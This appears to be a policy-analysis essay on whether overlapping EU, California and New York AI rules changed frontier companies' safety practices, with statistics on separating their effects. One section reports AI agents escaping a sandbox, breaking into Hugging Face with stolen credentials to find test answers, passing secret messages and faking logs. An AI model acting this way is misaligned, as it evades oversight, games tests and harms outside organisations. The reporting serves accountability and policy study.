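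A new panel could solve much of this problem by regrading the evidence from all four editions. The institute publishes its grading sheets, so the panel could use one set of indicators, leave out signatures and endorsements, and read the companies' files in random order. The graders would probably recognise many of the companies and dates, and earlier surveys would still have gaps. Even so, differences between the new scores would reflect what companies did or disclosed much more closely than differences between the published grades do.

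### Documents and conduct

Even with better grading, the documents being graded wouldn't be evidence of what companies do. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims, and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

In the frameworks domain, a company's grade can rise even when its commitments weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July 2026 results as a retreat because reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's from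 D+ to C−. Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and its grade reflected both that detail and the lost commitment.

Whistleblowing is one of the few areas where the institute compares a company's policy with its record. It rated Meta's policy 4.7 out of 10, not far below the highest rating, Anthropic's 5.7. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. They also found that the records of OpenAI, DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies. If policies and conduct differ this much on whistleblowing, which journalists and former employees can report on, they may differ at least as much on internal testing, which outsiders rarely see.

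The current-harms domain uses several safety tests that outsiders run on released models. These tests don't depend on a company's word, but they are less useful for tracking a company over time, because the models become more capable between editions and the tests change too. After July 2025, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added a set from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

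Regulators receive some of the missing information. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, with their analysis of its risks and their reasons for going ahead. They must keep the underlying records for at least ten years and provide them on request. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving each one. The Safety Index's graders would also learn a lot from the confidential summaries California receives about the risks of companies using their own models internally.

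These reports could fill part of the gap, but they are a weak measure of what the rules achieved. Companies began sending them because of the rules, so no equivalent reports from early 2025 exist for comparison. Companies also write the reports themselves, though the AI Office can check some of their claims by demanding access to a model.

The reports might be more useful for testing the public scores. Officials could grade a company's confidential reports from the spring of 2026 and compare the results with its public grades from July 2026. If companies with good public grades also did well on the confidential evidence, researchers would have more reason to trust the public grades from 2024 and early 2025. Otherwise, they would have to stop treating those grades as a measure of conduct. The comparison would be rough because it would cover only a handful of companies. Officials would have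 to do it themselves, or outside researchers would need access under strict secrecy.

The AI Office may also be able to study the effect of enforcement by comparing any reports it received in the year before it could impose fines with later ones. However, companies' lawyers may word the later reports more cautiously.

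## Why statistics cannot split changes made almost together

If a new panel regraded every company's evidence month by month using the same criteria, researchers would have a consistent measure of safety practice. Most would then turn to regression, which estimates how much each of several causes contributed to an outcome. Regression works well when the causes come and go at different times. But the EU's duties and SB 53 arrived within two months of each other and both have stayed, so even perfect scores would give researchers very little evidence for separating their effects.

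### A model with two rules and a trend

The simplest model that covers both rules and the improvement in AI models is:

Y(i, t) = a(i) + b × EU(t) + c × CA(t) + d × t + e(i, t)

- Y(i, t) is the safety score, out of 100, of company i in month t. January 2025 is month 1 and December 2026 is month 24.
- a(i) is the company's baseline, which allows Anthropic to start higher than Meta.
- EU(t) is a step. It equals 0 up to July 2025 and 1 from August, when the AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply.
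- CA(t) is the step for SB 53. It equals 0 up to September 2025 and 1 from October, because Newsom signed the law on 29 September.
- b and c are the effects of the two rules, in points.
- d is the number of points that scores gain every month anyway, as models become more capable and companies respond.
- e(i, t) is noise, meaning everything else that moves a score.

The model makes the researcher's task easier by assuming that each rule has its full effect immediately, that the effect is the same for every company, and that the two effects add up. Anticipation and overlapping duties make all three assumptions doubtful, but the two rules would be hard to separate even if they were true.

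Leaving the trend aside for a moment, the 24 months fall into three groups:

| Months | EU(t) | CA(t) | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2025 (7 months) | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| August–September 2025 (2 months) | 1 | 0 | baseline + b |
| October 2025–December 2026 (15 months) | 1 | 1 | baseline + b + c |

The regression estimates b by subtracting the first average from the second, and c by subtracting the second from the third. If the averages are 40, 47 and 52, the estimated effect is 7 points for the EU's rules and 5 points for SB 53.

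Both subtractions use the average for August and September 2025, because those are the only months in which one rule applied without the other. A regression can separate the effects of two rules only by using periods or companies that had one rule and not the other. In this example, each rule took effect on the same date for every company, so a regression would also depend on those two months.

### How much two months can support

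Statisticians call this problem collinearity. The two steps have the same value in 22 of the 24 months, and the correlation between them, r, is about 0.83. The usual measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor:

1 ÷ (1 − r²) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.83²) ≈ 3.2

Because the steps are correlated, the variance of each estimate is about 3.2 times what it would otherwise be, and the margin of error is about 1.8 times as wide. Adding the trend raises the variance factor to about 4.5 for SB 53 and about 3.5 for the EU's rules, because a steady rise also looks much like a step near the middle of the period.

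To see what this means in points, suppose that noise moves the average score by about 5 points from month to month (one standard deviation), and that each month's noise is independent of the last. The 95 per cent margins of error would be:

| Effect | Without a trend | With a linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules (b) | ±7.9 | ±8.2 |
| SB 53 (c) | ±7.4 | ±8.8 |
| Both together (b + c) | ±4.5 | ±8.5 |

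Without a trend, the joint effect of 12 points is clearly above zero, but neither of the separate effects (7 ± 7.9 and 5 ± 7.4) is. The joint effect is easier to estimate because it compares the first seven months with the last fifteen and doesn't depend on August and September. The errors in the separate estimates also offset each other, since noise that makes b too high will usually make c too low by a similar amount.

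The trend mostly makes the joint estimate less precise, nearly doubling its margin of error, so even a good estimate of the joint effect requires a defensible assumption about capability.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect companies' risk management. More data will help in estimating the rules' combined effect but will do very little to separate their individual effects, because that depends on just two months, August and September 2025. If the series ran to December 2030, the margin for SB 53 in the version without a trend would shrink only from 7.4 points to 7.0, and the margin for the EU's rules wouldn't shrink at all.

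Other events that coincide with the rules are a worse problem than random noise. GPT-5 and xAI's first full framework both came out in August 2025. Suppose the attention around these events raised scores by 4 points for those two months only. The regression could not separate this rise from the effect of the EU's rules, so it would attribute 7 points to the EU's rules instead of 3, and 5 points to SB 53 instead of 9. The total would still be right. But if the events made companies permanently more careful, the estimate for the EU's rules would be 4 points too high, and so would the total.

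A researcher could date SB 53 from January 2026, when it took effect, instead of from when it was signed. That would give five months with only the EU's rules, and the inflation factor in the model without a trend would fall from 3.2 to 1.7. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that no company responded to SB 53 in the last three months of 2025.

### Two causes with the same start date

In monthly data, a researcher would naturally treat DeepMind's framework revision of 22 September 2025 as starting in October, the first full month after it. The revision's column of zeros and ones is then identical to the column for SB 53.

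With two identical columns, the model contains c × CA(t) + f × CA(t), where f is the effect of the revision. This equals (c + f) × CA(t), so the researcher can estimate only the sum c + f, however many companies they add. If the sum is 5 points, SB 53 may have added 20 points while the revision took away 15.

When two columns are identical, most statistical programs drop one and report the whole 5 points under the name of the other. A reader who sees only the final table could easily mistake this for a finding about SB 53, when the researcher might have got the same number for DeepMind's revision by listing the columns in a different order.

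### Four index editions and eight framework revisions

Nobody has monthly scores, and the AI Safety Index comes out roughly every half-year, which is too infrequent to isolate even the two useful months. The table shows which causes were in place when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for each edition.

| Evidence up to | EU rules | SB 53, from signature | DeepMind's third framework | SB 53, from application |
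|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 November 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 June 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EU's duties, the signing of SB 53 and DeepMind's revision all fall between the second and third editions, so their columns are identical. The final text of the Code and the release of GPT-5 also fall in this gap, and only the combined effect of everything in it can be estimated.

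The six companies graded in all four editions averaged 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. Taking the first two editions as "before" and the last two as "after" gives a joint effect of 0.28 points on the index's 4.3-point scale. If the model also includes a trend that rises by the same amount with each edition, the joint effect falls to 0.07. Four averages are far too few to show which version is right, and the indicators and graders also changed.

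Dating SB 53 from January 2026 makes its column different from the others and produces a separate estimate for each rule, 0.33 points for the EU's and −0.11 for SB 53. But the second number is the difference between the last two editions, so it would include the effect of anything else that happened between November 2025 and June 2026, such as Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, xAI no longer answering the survey, or Governor Hochul signing the RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller frameworks that five companies published to approaching "US/EU compliance deadlines" and, rightly, doesn't try to separate the effects of the US and EU rules.

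*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the same difficulty with finer data. It measures how often companies change a commitment in their safety framework without clearly identifying the change in the accompanying changelog or announcement. Across eight revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the 392 changes that mattered. The rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to require companies to justify such changes, and 67 per cent for the five later ones.

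Zhu says that so few revisions can't support a causal claim, and fitting the two-rule model to the figures shows why. The two oldest revisions, by Anthropic and OpenAI, came before the EU's duties applied and had a combined rate of 56 per cent. DeepMind's September 2025 revision, at 75 per cent, is the only one with a known rate that came after the EU's duties applied but before SB 53, whether SB 53 is counted from its signature or from January. xAI also revised its framework in that period but published no account of the changes, so it has no rate. The model would estimate that the EU's rules made companies less open by 19 percentage points and that SB 53 made them more open by 8.

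Both estimates depend on how DeepMind described 32 changes in one document. If it had clearly identified eight more of them, its rate would have been 50 per cent and both estimates would have changed sign. The EU's rules would then seem to have made companies more open by 6 points, and SB 53 would seem to have made them less open by 17.

### Simulated laws in fifty states

Researchers who study American state laws have faced this problem for years, because states often pass several laws on the same subject at once. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, tested how badly it distorts results. They started with real opioid overdose death rates in 50 states from 1999 to 2016 (900 observations). They picked 5 or 30 states at random, pretended that these had passed two laws, and changed the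 death rates by a known amount for each law. Because they knew the true effects, they could check whether standard methods recovered them. They repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of conditions.

When the two laws had passed within about a year of each other and the analysis left out the second, the average error in the first law's estimated effect was 82 per cent of the true effect with a model that predicts each year's death rate from the previous year's, and 90 per cent with a model that gives every state and every year its own baseline. An error of 90 per cent means that a law that really prevents 10 deaths appears to prevent 19, because the estimate includes most of the other law's effect. With three to four years between the laws, the error fell to about 7 per cent in the first model but was still 45 per cent in the second, which is more like the model for AI companies above.

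Including both laws almost removed the average error, which fell below 2 per cent in the first model, but made the estimates less precise. The variance was notably larger for laws passed within a year of each other than for laws further apart, and Griffin and colleagues warn that a researcher may then wrongly conclude that an effective law did nothing. An imprecise estimate, like a biased one, does not show a legislator which law to keep.

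Two of the harder conditions in the simulation resemble the situation in AI. In one, the same law always came first. The first model then overestimated that law's effect by 11 to 23 per cent and underestimated the other's by 6 to 24 per cent, even though it included both laws. Griffin and colleagues explain that the data contain no cases of the second law without the first. For companies subject to both the EU's rules and California's SB 53, the EU's always came first, so a similar bias would attribute some of SB 53's effect to the EU's rules.

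In the other condition, each law took three years to reach its full effect. For laws passed within a year of each other, this increased the variance eightfold. AI safety rules probably work gradually too.

Many researchers ignore the problem. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of 145 opioid policy studies, 94 of which didn't account for any other policy. They also cite Matthay and colleagues, who found that only a third of social policy studies explicitly considered whether other policies had arrived at the same time.

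Studies of frontier AI would have far less data than the simulation, which had 900 observations. The four editions of the Safety Index contain 30 company scores, so margins of error would be about five and a half times as wide if everything else were equal. With fifty companies instead of five in the monthly example, the margin of error for SB 53 would fall from 7.4 points to 2.3, provided each company's noise was independent of the others'. An event that affected all fifty in August 2025 would still distort the split between the rules' effects as much as it would with five.

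Griffin and colleagues also had 20 or 45 states with neither law, depending on the condition, to show what would have happened to death rates without the laws. Researchers often use such a group to remove the effects of shared events, by giving each period its own term in the model. That method fails when a rule covers every company from the same day. A separate term for each month would absorb the effect of GPT-5's release, but it would also absorb the effects of both rules, so neither could be estimated. In the simulation, though, adding a few states that had passed only one of the laws made the estimates more accurate and more precise.

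### The argument over COVID-19 lockdowns

When the data can't separate the effects of several changes, a model's assumptions may determine how much effect is attributed to each, sometimes without the modellers noticing. Epidemiologists argued about this in 2020, after European governments closed schools, banned events and ordered people to stay at home, all within a few weeks.

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) studied eleven countries that introduced their measures between 2 and 29 March. Working backwards from deaths, they estimated that the measures together had cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 82 per cent. They credited lockdowns with a reduction of 81 per cent and said the other measures had come too close together to estimate separately.

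Their model assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last measure a country introduced could have an additional effect specific to that country. The last measure was a lockdown in most countries, but in Sweden, which never had one, it was a ban on public events.

Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and examined the results for Sweden. According to the model, banning public events had cut transmission by 71 per cent in Sweden and by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that the same measure worked more than thirty times as well in Sweden as elsewhere. Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model was attributing nearly all of the reduction to whichever measure came last.

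Soltesz and colleagues tested this by changing the Swedish dates to equally reasonable alternatives. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban. It had also moved older students to online teaching but kept schools open for younger children, which could be coded as closing schools or not. Each choice made a different measure the last one, and each time the model attributed most of the fall in transmission to that measure. Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures had helped to slow the virus, but objected that the model could fit the deaths in too many ways, so its conclusion about lockdowns came partly from its assumptions.

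Flaxman and five co-authors replied in the same issue of Nature. They conceded that data from a single country couldn't separate the effects of the measures. In the country-by-country analyses, the estimated effects of lockdowns and event bans had a correlation of −0.59, so a larger estimate for one tended to go with a smaller estimate for the other. (In the AI example without a trend, the correlation for the EU's rules and SB 53 is −0.83, which makes their effects even harder to separate.) But they had wanted to know what worked in most countries, and they argued that combining data from eleven countries answered that question.

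They had good evidence for this. Their published model gave much the same results when they left out one country at a time, whereas the results of the simpler model their critics used changed markedly depending on whether it included Sweden. Even that simpler model gave a 76 per cent probability that lockdowns were the most effective measure. They also simulated epidemics with the real dates, giving one measure a large effect and the others small ones, and their model correctly identified the measure with the large effect.

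The reply makes a strong case that the result didn't depend on one unusual country, but it is less convincing about the size of the effect. In the model, transmission changes only on days when a government introduces a measure, so if people had already begun to stay at home because the news frightened them, the estimated effect of the measures would include some of the effect of that caution. The artificial epidemics included a hidden influence, but it arrived at a random time. In March 2020, fear was presumably growing in the same weeks as the restrictions were introduced, which makes their effects much harder to separate. Flaxman and his co-authors acknowledged that the test showed only that their model could find a strong effect where one existed, and that ruling out other explanations would take further evidence.

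Likewise, anyone who modeled AI companies as changing their safety practices only when a law arrives would credit legislators with precautions that companies took because of their own test results.

Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, tested how much such estimates depend on assumptions. They used data on nine measures in 41 countries to compare eight models, including the one by Flaxman and colleagues, under more than 600 sets of conditions. School and university closures coincided so often that the researchers estimated only their joint effect, which was consistently among the largest.

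Stay-at-home orders, by contrast, were consistently among the least effective measures, which seems to contradict the 81 per cent for lockdowns. Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since Sharma and colleagues counted business closures separately. They also note that governments almost always ordered people to stay at home when several other measures were already in place. Their estimate is therefore the effect of adding an order to those measures, and we can infer little from it about what an order would do alone. Any estimate for SB 53 would have the same limitation, because nobody has seen how it affects a large developer that isn't also subject to the EU's rules.

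The COVID-19 researchers eventually got better data. Soltesz and colleagues had expected that separate effects might become measurable as governments lifted measures and brought them back. By January 2021, Flaxman was saying that there had been so many second and third lockdowns that their effects were "clearly visible with the naked eye", according to the blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021). He suggested looking at Ireland's case numbers and trying to guess the week its lockdown began. The AI rules don't yet provide this kind of data, because the EU and California have each introduced their rules once and have not lifted them.

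## Duties that only one rule imposes

The EU's rules and SB 53 arrived too close together for their dates to separate their effects, but their requirements differ. The EU's Code, for example, lists harmful manipulation among the risks a company must assess, and SB 53 doesn't. If companies that signed the Code begin to cover manipulation, and none of them did before, the Code is a more likely cause than SB 53.

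A single-rule duty is an obligation that only one of the overlapping rules imposes. It provides good evidence of that rule's effect if no company was already doing what the duty requires, nothing else gave companies a reason to start, and outsiders can see whether they did.

The first two conditions concern what a company would have done without the rule. Let p(1) be the probability that it adopts the behaviour by some date with the rule in place, and p(0) the probability that it does so without the rule. If the rule never discourages the behaviour, then for a company that did adopt it, the probability that it would not have done so without the rule is:

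(p(1) − p(0)) ÷ p(1)

Suppose p(1) is 90 per cent. If the company had no other reason to act, p(0) might be 10 per cent, and the rule would very probably (89 per cent) have made the difference. If the company had been working on the subject for years, p(0) might be 60 per cent, and the answer would fall to 33 per cent. A second rule with the same duty also raises p(0), because the company would have had to comply with that one anyway. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

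### Where the rules differ

The table compares eight duties, using the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the part of the Code for the most advanced models), the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive, and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Duty | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | Shared? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
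| Public framework | Summary, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Shared, but weaker in the Code | Yes |
| Public report at model release | Summary, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | Shared, but weaker in the Code | Yes |
| Confidential model report to the AI Office | Yes | No | No | Code only | No |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Company must disclose how far it used them | Same as SB 53 | Code only, as a requirement | Partly |
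| Harmful manipulation as a covered risk | Yes | No | No | Code only | If the company publishes that part of its framework |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | Yes | SB 53 only, until 1 January 2027 | No |
| Whistleblower notices to staff | Only as an example of good practice | Yes | No | SB 53 only | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cyberattack | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty shared, deadlines differ | No |

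New York copied so much of California's text that few duties are unique to the RAISE Act. One of the clearest is that a privately held large developer must give the state the names of everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. These disclosures will be clearly attributable to the RAISE Act, but it is hard to see how they will make a model safer.

Outside evaluation matters far more. Under the Code, a company must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The state laws only require a company to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. California's release reports could therefore supply evidence about the Code's effect, but they became compulsory five months after the EU's duties began, and some companies used outside testers before those duties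 began. SecureBio, for example, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. A useful comparison would have to look at how much time and access the testers got. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. Neither state law requires this estimate, and companies have little reason to volunteer it, so a date range in a company's framework would be strong evidence that the Code prompted it. But the company can leave the estimate out of the public summary.

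### Manipulation in DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation in September 2025 looks at first like a good match for the Code, which Google had signed and which had been published in final form 74 days earlier. DeepMind uses the same term as the Code and describes it similarly, as both refer to changing people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. Two days after the Code came out, Henry Papadatos reported in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's existing framework fully covered all four of the Code's risks, and that Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all.

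SB 53 is a poor explanation for the addition. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or escape control. A model that persuaded millions of voters of something false would not meet this definition. The RAISE Act now uses the same one.

DeepMind's own research is a much stronger alternative explanation for the new threshold. In March 2024, eight months before the Code's first draft, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of how well Gemini models could persuade and deceive people. Flynn and colleagues credited research on manipulation when they announced the threshold. DeepMind could plausibly have added it without prompting from the EU.

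But the research doesn't explain the date very well. DeepMind published its first framework two months after the persuasion tests and its second in February 2025, and neither had a threshold for manipulation. What changed between February and September may have been the Code, more persuasive models, or research that had finally become good enough to base a threshold on. DeepMind's internal plans from the spring of 2025 might show which. Without them, the addition of the threshold is good evidence that the Code prompted it rather than SB 53, but only weak evidence that the Code prompted it rather than DeepMind's own work.

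OpenAI is a clearer case. It tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework, from December 2023, without any law requiring it, then dropped the category in April 2025. In May 2026 it included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, but still left manipulation out of the main categories in its voluntary framework. Both frameworks applied to the same models, so if new research or stronger models had persuaded OpenAI that manipulation belonged among its most serious risks, one would expect to find it among the main risks in both. The difference between the two frameworks is due to the Code.

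The effect was small, however. The Code probably led OpenAI to include manipulation in the document. But as Papadatos explains, the Code also expects companies to define measurable levels of risk in advance, and OpenAI set none for manipulation. OpenAI did not decide how manipulative a model would have to be before the company held it back.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Until New York's law takes effect, SB 53 is the only one of the three rules that requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Although this duty is almost useless to outside researchers, it is important because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

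California limits access to the summaries to officials who need to know what is in them. The yearly state reports that begin in 2027 must cover incidents, but the law doesn't require them to cover the summaries, so the public may never learn even how many arrived. Nor does the law fix their timing very firmly. A company may replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" of its own, as long as it tells the state in writing. (New York's office will have to agree to any such change.)

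Legislators don't seem to know whether companies are complying either. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, which is responsible for the subject, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Pho reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Companies on the default schedule should have sent two rounds of summaries by then, and her remark is not evidence that they failed to.

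The law also largely lets companies decide what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal use companies should disclose. It proposes a list that includes how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. Under the proposal, companies could publish general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators. If California asked for the same items each quarter, its officials could at least compare one company's answers over time.

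Some information about internal use has become public even though SB 53 didn't require the companies to publish it. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models, and Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. They also describe how David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

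The Code partly overlaps even here, because it requires companies to describe in a confidential model report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. But the AI Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market. Papadatos notes that the Code does not cover a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own research.

If a company begins to assess models it never intends to sell, that is an expected effect of SB 53 but not of the Code. Anthropic's promise in February 2026 to publish Risk Reports that include some internal models therefore fits SB 53 better than the Code. So does DeepMind's decision to review large internal deployments, although that came before SB 53 was law. Neither is strong evidence, since a company whose models can speed up AI research has its own reason to check what they are doing.

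California's officials could run a better test by asking each company when it first assessed the risks of internal use and requesting the earlier assessments. If a company had none before the autumn of 2025 and a full set by March 2026, SB 53 would be the most likely explanation.

### Reports on the day of release

The rules overlap more on what a company must publish when it releases a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the time of release that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card that contains all this is enough. The Code requires a much fuller report to the AI Office by the same day, though the Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Code requires a public summary only under certain conditions, so until 2027 SB 53 is nearly the only rule that requires a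 public report on launch day.

Before 2026, some developers published safety documentation late or not at all. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, about three weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Papadatos wrote that July that companies provided model cards inconsistently and that many cards left out safety tests entirely.

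Several companies were already publishing safety reports on time in 2025, so a run of punctual reports from 2026 would not by itself show that California's law ended these failures. Anthropic published its safety report for Claude Opus 4 on launch day in May, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Google had gone from three weeks late to on time in under four months, before California's legislature passed SB 53. Bad publicity and the approach of the EU's duties better explain that change.

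In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published the model's safety report at launch, whereas the previous spring critics were complaining that such reports were missing. This change is consistent with SB 53 having made launch-day reports routine, but OpenAI usually published them for its major models anyway.

A fairer test would look at the kinds of releases that companies used to launch without a report, such as minor updates and models they didn't consider frontier models. SB 53 covers substantially modified versions of existing models as well as new models. For each release in 2025 and 2026, a researcher could record the number of days between launch and report, and whether the report gave the results of risk assessments. If SB 53 had an effect, the largest change should be among the kinds of releases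 that used to go without a report, and it should come around January 2026.

Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell which models SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and companies rarely publish that figure. If a model has no report, outsiders may not know whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The EU presumes that its duties apply from 10^25 operations. SB 53 doesn't require a launch-day report for a model between the two thresholds, so it can have contributed to one only indirectly, by making such reports a habit.

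### What the Hugging Face intrusion triggered

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face allows a more direct comparison because it met two different definitions of a reportable incident.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

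According to Mission Local, METR's later investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

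| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), leading to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported harm near the required scale |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
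| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to produce deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear, because OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking. Agents that falsify their own logs are arguably deceiving their developer. The state could still have decided that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The agents' actions on Hugging Face's servers, which were what alarmed the public, did not by themselves require a report.

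New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident, so if New York interprets it the same way, the 72-hour period would not start.

The Code, by contrast, requires a company to send a first report within five days when its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if nobody is hurt. The five days start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that is slow to discover this has longer to report. Later reports must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns, such as near misses.

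OpenAI filed a serious incident report in the EU, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). SB 53 required no report, at least as California's officials read it, so that law can't be the reason for the filing. The EU's rules are the most likely cause. This is about as close as the public record comes to a clean result for the single-rule test, since most of the effects in question can't be traced even to a likely cause.

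Whether the rules required the report is less certain. Hennis doubts that they did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One possible difficulty is that the Act covers models on the market, and the attack involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. If the Act didn't require the report, it still influenced OpenAI by making the company cautious about a regulator that could fine it from 2 August.

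The filing also did little to inform the public, which would have known about the intrusion without either rule. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI then published a blog post explaining its role. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from that post.

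The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI reported one incident but not the other under the same rule, which suggests that the duty had some effect but still leaves companies a lot of room to interpret it.

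Investigators' powers to ask questions may prove more useful than the duty to report. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. The complaint he filed in November alleged more than 80 losses of control, a figure that had not emerged from SB 53's reporting system.

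The narrow definition also affects anyone who uses California's incident figures. The state's first yearly report could correctly list no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that year that their agents had got into other organisations' systems. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Chen (2026) writes in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI agrees the law is too weak and has asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

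### Why the most important duties are the hardest to test

The duties likely to matter most are to write a safety framework, follow it, assess a model before release and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. All three rules include some version of these, because a duty that everyone considers essential tends to end up in every law. The duties that only one rule imposes often produce confidential documents, like the reports to the AI Office, or are minor, like New York's list of owners.

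A whistleblower notice is only a document, but an employee who knows that the law protects her may report something that no official would otherwise have discovered. Researchers could ask staff whether and when they received a notice. SB 53's special protections cover employees based in California, so a company that sent notices to its San Francisco office but not its New York one would almost certainly be responding to that law, while a company that sent them to everyone might also be following the Code's suggestion.

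A clear result on a minor duty is weak evidence about the effect of the rest of a rule. If OpenAI added manipulation to a framework because of the Code, then somebody there took the Code seriously enough to change a document, and the same person presumably read the parts about testing and security. But adding a risk to a document takes little effort, while delaying a profitable model costs a lot of money, so a company could easily do the first for a regulator and refuse to do the second.

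## Companies outside a rule, and dates still to come

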